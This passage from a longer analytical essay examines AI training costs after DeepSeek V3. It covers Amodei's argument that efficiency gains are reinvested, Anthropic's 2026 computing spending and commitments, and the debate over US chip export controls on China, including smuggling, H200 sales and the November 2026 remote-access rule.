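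Amodei revealed that a leading product in 2024 need not have come from its maker's most expensive training run. A mid-sized model like Sonnet costs less to serve to each customer than a large one, and Sonnet may have cost about as much to train as the weaker GPT-4. Anyone who assumed that a company's best or most popular product came from its largest run would therefore have underestimated the cost of that run or overestimated the cost of the product.

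### When savings lead to more spending

Amodei answered the economic objection by arguing that companies reinvest what they save. He wrote that gains in efficiency end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by a company's financial resources. He expected American and Chinese companies to soon apply DeepSeek's methods to models costing several billion dollars, and to get better models than they had planned for the same money or more.

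This doesn't follow from efficiency alone. Let B be the training budget and e the efficiency, so that the ability of the model depends on e × B. Suppose the money a company can earn from the model grows with the logarithm of that product. The company then chooses B to maximize

a × ln(e × B) − B

where a is a constant. The best choice is B = a, whatever the value of e. Cheaper training gives this company a better model but leaves its budget exactly where it was. The budget rises with efficiency only if earnings grow faster than the logarithm, so that each further tenfold increase in effective spending brings in more than the one before. If earnings level off, the budget falls.

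Ability on Amodei's curve grows with the logarithm of spending, so his argument requires later gains to be worth more than earlier ones. He means this when he writes that the value at the end of the curve is "so high". This is plausible for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while 99% accuracy per step raises the completion rate to 90%. A customer who would pay little for the first model might pay a great deal for the second.

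The argument also depends on the trend continuing. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had measured it when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 and had forecast that it would last up to $10 billion. The trend has held over a very wide range, but that doesn't guarantee it will hold through the next tenfold increase.

Lastly, buyers have to pay, and soon enough. Amodei was less sure of this than of the technology. In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered in February, he said Anthropic was spending more cautiously than its larger rivals because a slight miscalculation could ruin it. He did not know how many years would pass between very powerful models and "the trillions in revenue".

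Prices for running models suggest that costs can fall while frontier models remain expensive. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13x a year since 2023. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Gundlach and colleagues measured a slower decline, but observed that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Many customers bought more capable models instead of keeping all of the savings.

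### What companies spent after V3

DeepSeek itself used more computing for its next major version. V4, which it released in April 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on about 33 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

or roughly three times V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. If DeepSeek had trained V4 as efficiently as V3 and paid the same $2 an hour, pretraining would have cost about $16 million. That is a conversion from the operation count, not a price from DeepSeek. The count also omits reinforcement learning, the stage on which Amodei expected companies to spend hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

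Over the 16 months between the two releases, DeepSeek's pretraining compute grew about 2.3x a year. Although the company is best known for cheap training, it chose to train a bigger model, as one would expect from Amodei's argument. But its compute grew more slowly than that of the leading developers. Epoch AI, on a page it updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and their training costs 3.5x a year.

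If training costs grow from GPT-4's $40 million at Epoch AI's rate of 3.5x a year, the largest run in December 2026 would cost about $4.4 billion. At the older rate of 2.4x a year, it would cost $1.1 billion. Both figures extrapolate over nearly four years, and the higher one assumes that Epoch AI's rate applies to the same measure of cost.

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026, and an amended version with third-quarter results a week later. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported a computing cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter. That figure includes serving customers, running experiments and training every model in progress, so although it is a thousand times the figure for V3, it does not show how much a single training run cost.

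By the third quarter the bill had reached $9.9 billion. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. Some of the rise reflects higher prices. In the third quarter Anthropic spent about $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

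Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. That split can't simply be used to estimate how much of the 2026 computing bill paid for training, because it is based on a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 60 cents of every dollar of revenue went to serving customers. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so at that margin serving customers would have cost $19.9 billion. That is more than its entire computing bill, so the cost of serving customers must have fallen a lot relative to revenue.

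Suppose, for illustration, that half of the nine-month bill went to research and training. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of such spending at three other companies. At those shares, Anthropic would have spent roughly $0.9 billion to $2.1 billion on the final runs of all the models it released in that period.

This would be consistent with Cottier and colleagues' projection of a first billion-dollar run around the start of 2027. It is well short of the $10 billion that Amodei thought a single model might cost in 2026. A run that size would have cost more than half of what Anthropic spent on computing in nine months. His figure for 2024 also looks high. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI's final runs that year cost about $480 million in total, half of what Amodei gave for one model then in training. Their estimates cover only released models, so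 they would miss a more expensive run that OpenAI abandoned or held back. The evidence suggests that Amodei was right that budgets would keep rising but overestimated the cost of a single run.

### Commitments, and who pays for them

His forecast of $100 billion projects has held up better, at least as a description of what companies commit to. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's October prospectus left the total of its future commitments blank. Journalists added them up themselves, and their totals vary with what they counted. Kanchwala's headline gave $518 billion. Forlini added $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027 to $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven infrastructure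 contracts and got $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

In its amended prospectus, Anthropic puts its total commitments at $895.4 billion. This covers purchase commitments and leases signed by September 30, 2026, or afterward, including leases that have not begun. Almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

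The $69.8 billion due within twelve months is a better guide to current training budgets than a sum spread over two decades. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $39 billion a year on computing, so it has committed to spend considerably more than it does now. The two amounts are not strictly comparable, since some of the commitments may pay for equipment that Anthropic will use for years.

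So far, customers have paid for a large part of this. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier. Revenue grew in the third quarter even though price reductions and discounts had cost the company about $600 million since the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. This is evidence against the economic objection, because customers kept buying from a leading company while cheap competitors put pressure on prices and Chinese companies offered capable open models.

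Anthropic has less room for error than its growth suggests. The ratio of its revenue to its computing costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, though $2 billion of its expenses were non-cash charges for matching donations. Its customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, while it had promised suppliers $895.4 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, add that more than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies also invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays or earns through each of them, so outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue it would lose if one of them reduced its dealings with Anthropic.

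### What cheaper training means for timelines

Cheaper training brings a given ability sooner, all else being equal. Suppose some future ability requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, where effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently a company uses it. If efficiency per dollar grows by a factor g each year and budgets by a factor s, the wait in years is

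ln(1,000) / ln(g × s)

| Efficiency growth (g) | Budget growth (s) | Years to reach 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.4x | 3.1 |
| 6x | 2.4x | 2.6 |
| 6x | 1.6x | 3.1 |
| 4x | none | 5.0 |

If V3 was on trend, as Amodei argued, there is no reason to change g, and the date stays the same. If V3 beat the trend, the date moves closer. Cheap training could delay the date only if it led companies to cut their budget growth by a larger factor than efficiency growth had risen, but Anthropic's spending increased through September 2026.

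If the largest training runs cost $1 billion to $2 billion, forecasters who expected $10 billion runs by 2026 overestimated spending by a factor of five to ten. At the combined rate in the first row of the table, companies make up a shortfall of that size in about nine months to a year. So even an error this large moves the date by only about a year or less, provided that efficiency keeps improving and budgets keep growing.

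In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In the February 2026 interview he said that models amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data center could exist in one to two years, or between February 2027 and February 2028. That range overlaps his original one only from February to December 2027.

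In its amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That threshold is narrower because it concerns how much AI speeds up AI development, and in November 2026 Anthropic described it as still ahead. As of December 2026, Amodei's forecast has not come true, and it has a little over a year left.

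## Whether cheap training weakens the case for chip export controls

Amodei wrote his January 2025 essay mainly to defend export controls, the US rules that restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China. V3 had prompted several objections to them. The simplest was that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the best American models. Others thought the controls had backfired by leaving DeepSeek short of chips, which forced it to invent cheaper methods. Another objection was that if a model of a given ability needs fewer chips every year, a limit on China's chips should matter less every year too.

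### Amodei's case for the controls

Amodei forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He argued that cheap training doesn't lower that requirement, because companies put their savings into better models and because his forecast already assumed that costs would fall. He expected several American companies to have enough chips by 2026 or 2027 but was unsure whether China would.

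Amodei's next premise is that only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips. He thought Chinese chips would not compete with American ones soon. Huawei's Ascend series was much less capable than Nvidia's best chip, and he saw no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips outside China, which suggested Huawei was struggling to supply even its home market.

Amodei's last premise is political. If both the US and China had such AI, he expected China to put more talent and money into military uses. Together with its large industrial base, he thought, this might give China the lead in everything. He preferred that only the US and its allies have such AI. He granted that their lead might be temporary, but thought they might make it last by using AI to build better AI.

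V3's training cost is relevant only to how many chips are needed. A reader can accept everything Amodei wrote about V3 and still reject the controls, for instance by doubting that a US lead over China would last or that parity would be so dangerous.

### Legal chips and smuggled ones

| Chip | Sale to China |
|---|---|
| H100 | banned since its release |
| H800 | allowed under the first rules of 2022, banned in October 2023 |
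| H20 | still allowed in January 2025, when Amodei wanted it banned |
| H200 | license applications considered case by case since January 2026 |

V3 is weak evidence that the controls failed, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The H800 matches the H100 except for its slower links between chips, so the first, loosely drawn rules did fairly little to hinder a good team like DeepSeek's.

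Amodei wrote that any H100s DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled. Nvidia, however, had said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. Amodei took the reported mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s. He also argued that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. In his view, smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide, and a million chips may be physically difficult to move.

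Later evidence casts some doubt on that claim. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. That is two and a half times what Amodei thought DeepSeek's whole fleet had cost, though prosecutors did find out about it.

SemiAnalysis has since reported a much larger total. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary, the firm's data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The summary relies on SemiAnalysis alone and doesn't break the figure down by route or date. If the figure is roughly right, China already has chips in the quantity Amodei thought would be hard to smuggle.

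Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in data centers in Southeast Asia. US law at the time covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

### Whether scarcity helped DeepSeek

V3's design gives some support to the objection that export controls backfire. The H800's slower links gave DeepSeek more reason to overlap data transfers with arithmetic. But a mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip, so a company with plenty of H100s would have wanted them too.

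Amodei argued that DeepSeek did not have substantially fewer resources than American companies, so the controls were not the main reason it innovated. This fits poorly with his claim that they were working, because if DeepSeek was hardly short of chips, the controls had not yet done much. He expected their effect to show in the next generation of clusters, where he thought the resource gap would grow greatly.

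Chinese executives have described the chip shortage as serious. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, collected some of their statements in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, prepared for a Senate hearing. In July 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said money had never been the company's problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem and said tighter controls would widen the gap with the US in the short term. Executives who want to buy more chips have a reason to complain, but Liang made his statement five months before V3 came out, when he did not yet have a famous model to explain.

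Anthropic adds that better methods multiply the value of computing power rather than replace it. Finding them also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. This is consistent with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs use a minority of research computing power. A company with few chips may look harder for savings, but it can test fewer ideas. DeepSeek published V3's methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too.

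### How much time a chip shortage buys

The objection about falling chip requirements can be worked out with a simple example, which is not Amodei's. Suppose that two countries use the same methods, that efficiency rises 4x a year for both (Amodei's guess), and that neither adds chips. If one has k times fewer chips, it reaches any given level of ability later by

ln(k) / ln(4) years

For a tenfold shortage that is about 1.7 years, the time it takes for methods to become ten times as efficient, so that one chip does the work of ten. For a threefold shortage it is about 0.8 years. The delay depends on how fast efficiency rises:

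| Annual efficiency gain | Delay from a threefold shortage | Delay from a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 4x | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 10x | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |

Cheap training only partly weakens the case for chip export controls. The country with more chips keeps an advantage as training becomes more efficient. When the country with fewer chips reaches a given level of ability, the other can still train with ten times as much effective compute. But controls cannot keep a particular ability from China permanently. A model that takes a million chips to train today would take about 62,500 in two years at Amodei's rate of efficiency gains, close to the number that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer.

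Controls therefore provide time, and their value depends on how people use it. Anthropic gives an example from computer security. Its model Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If American companies have such a model a year before Chinese ones, they can use the year to repair their systems. Firefox's developers, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025.

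If both countries' stocks of chips grow 2.4x a year, with the tenfold gap unchanged, the delay in the example falls from 1.7 years to 1.0. It also falls if Chinese companies learn from American ones, through published papers or by training on American models' outputs, because they can then improve faster than the leader while they catch up. The delay grows if the country with more chips finds better methods sooner and keeps them secret, which Anthropic expects to happen as models take over more of the research.

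Anthropic's paper claims that closing the loopholes could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study estimating that, under stricter controls, the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. An elevenfold gap gives a delay of 21 months if stocks are fixed, as in the example, and 13 months if they grow 2.4x a year. Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the elevenfold estimate is, but a chip advantage of that size would not be enough to produce a 24-month lead.

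### Whether a year or two would matter

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that such a short period would decide much. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he points out that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's later paper has it arriving by 2028. He writes that people have been telling him since 2017 that it was two years away.

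Ding objects even more strongly to the claim that AI would quickly change the balance of power. Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communication, transport and logistics, and less through weapons. He also doubts that China would be better at using AI if the two countries' models were equally good, because Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

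Ding also objects that Anthropic considers only two futures, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which China is level with it and authoritarian governments set the rules. He thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world, and he notes that the two countries' industries are closely linked. For example, the American search company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

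Events since May have weakened Ding's point about timelines more than his point about armies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Ding allows that this could make AI different from earlier technologies but gives the possibility little weight, as one of his readers complained. Even so, an army takes much longer to reorganize around a model than a laboratory takes to improve one.

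If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a delay of one or two years matters little, and the drawbacks of the controls have time to grow. Ding names two: China may develop its own advanced chips sooner, and suppliers may reorganize so that future controls cannot reach them.

The evidence on Chinese chipmaking is mixed. Allen agrees that US restrictions made China's government and companies more eager to do without American technology, but the memory-chip maker YMTC already had more than 800 people working on this in 2019, before any significant US export control applied to it. Greater motivation also doesn't guarantee success. China came to dominate solar cells without any export controls to motivate it, while SMIC, its most advanced maker of logic chips, has been stuck for years on a manufacturing process that the leading companies have moved past. Anthropic cites an analysis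 of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. So far the controls appear to have slowed China's advanced chipmaking more than they have sped it up, though that could change over the longer period Ding has in mind.

Chinese commentators question Anthropic's motives. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which People's Daily reprinted from the state-run Global Times, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that Amodei wants to protect his company from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, adds that a company gets a higher valuation if its product seems to decide the fate of nations. Anthropic does have both interests, and it filed for a stock market listing six weeks later. These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's figures, but they don't show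 that Amodei's argument is wrong. As a state newspaper, the Global Times also has an interest in the dispute.

### Why a small gap does not settle the matter

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that three years of tightening controls produced no lasting Chinese lag and that the gap narrowed. They suspect that the controls forced China to build a cheap, open alternative and give it away. They cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. The share going to Chinese open models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Traffic share measures popularity, which depends heavily on price, and is weaker evidence of ability.

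DeepSeek's own assessment, which put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, supports critics of the controls. Amodei had compared V3 to American models that were seven to ten months older. The two estimates come from parties with opposite interests, so they are only weak evidence that the gap is narrowing, but neither suggests a gap of years.

A small gap between Chinese and American models is not a strong argument against the controls, because it doesn't show how China would have done without them. At 4x a year, a lag of three to six months corresponds to a shortfall of only 1.4x to 2x in effective compute. If DeepSeek's shortage of chips was worse than that, it made up the difference in other ways, perhaps through better engineering or by learning from American models. It may also have had banned chips. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its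 latest model on them.

The same lag could therefore mean that chips matter less than Amodei thinks, or that the US enforced its rules badly. It is also possible that Chinese companies would be level or ahead if they could buy chips freely, though nobody can observe that alternative. Allen thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that China would have built the first cluster of a million chips if the US had not blocked exports.

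Between V3 and V4, DeepSeek's pretraining compute grew much more slowly than that of the leading developers. This is some evidence that a chip shortage limited the company, especially since its chief executive said that money was not the obstacle. But DeepSeek may also have had other reasons to keep V4 small.

### From H200 sales to the rule of November 2026

US chip export policy both tightened and loosened during this debate. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips across much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Quartz (2026), this left it unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a license to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department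 office that runs the controls, stated in guidance that these subsidiaries had needed one since 2023.

The government became more permissive on direct sales. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is newer than the H100 but one generation behind Nvidia's best chips. BIS put this into effect in January with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licenses, but it now reviews applications case by case if the seller meets conditions including sufficient US supply and independent testing in the US, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

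A week later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He had wanted to keep millions of such chips out of China, and by then Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. The think tank IFP estimated that the chips' combined computing power was about that of one laboratory the size of OpenAI.

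Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). American reluctance doesn't seem to explain this, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* found that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Graylin and Rosenwasser attribute this to Beijing, which discouraged Chinese companies from buying H200s to steer demand toward Chinese chips. They conclude that China is not racing for the most capable AI above all else.

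Amodei had written that only export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, but for some months China's own government did much to keep them out. This episode also counts against the idea that selling chips to China would slow its drive for independence, because Beijing protected its chipmakers even when the US offered a better product.

On November 19, 2026, the US restricted the rental of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new BIS rule. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or little more than a third of the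 cluster that trained V3.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their disputes over AI chips remained unresolved there, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

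Amodei had asked for a crackdown on remote access two months earlier. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay also urged the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He predicted that these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

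In January 2025, Amodei valued a lead over China for the power it would give democracies. By September 2026, he also wanted leading companies to use the time to slow down, and thought an extra year or two of work on AI safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But a slowdown that long would use up a lead of 12 to 24 months, unless China slowed down too or the lead kept growing.

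In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang, quoted in People's Daily, finds it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back, and Ding also warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation. Anthropic argues instead that talks are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. In September 2026, while the controls were in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
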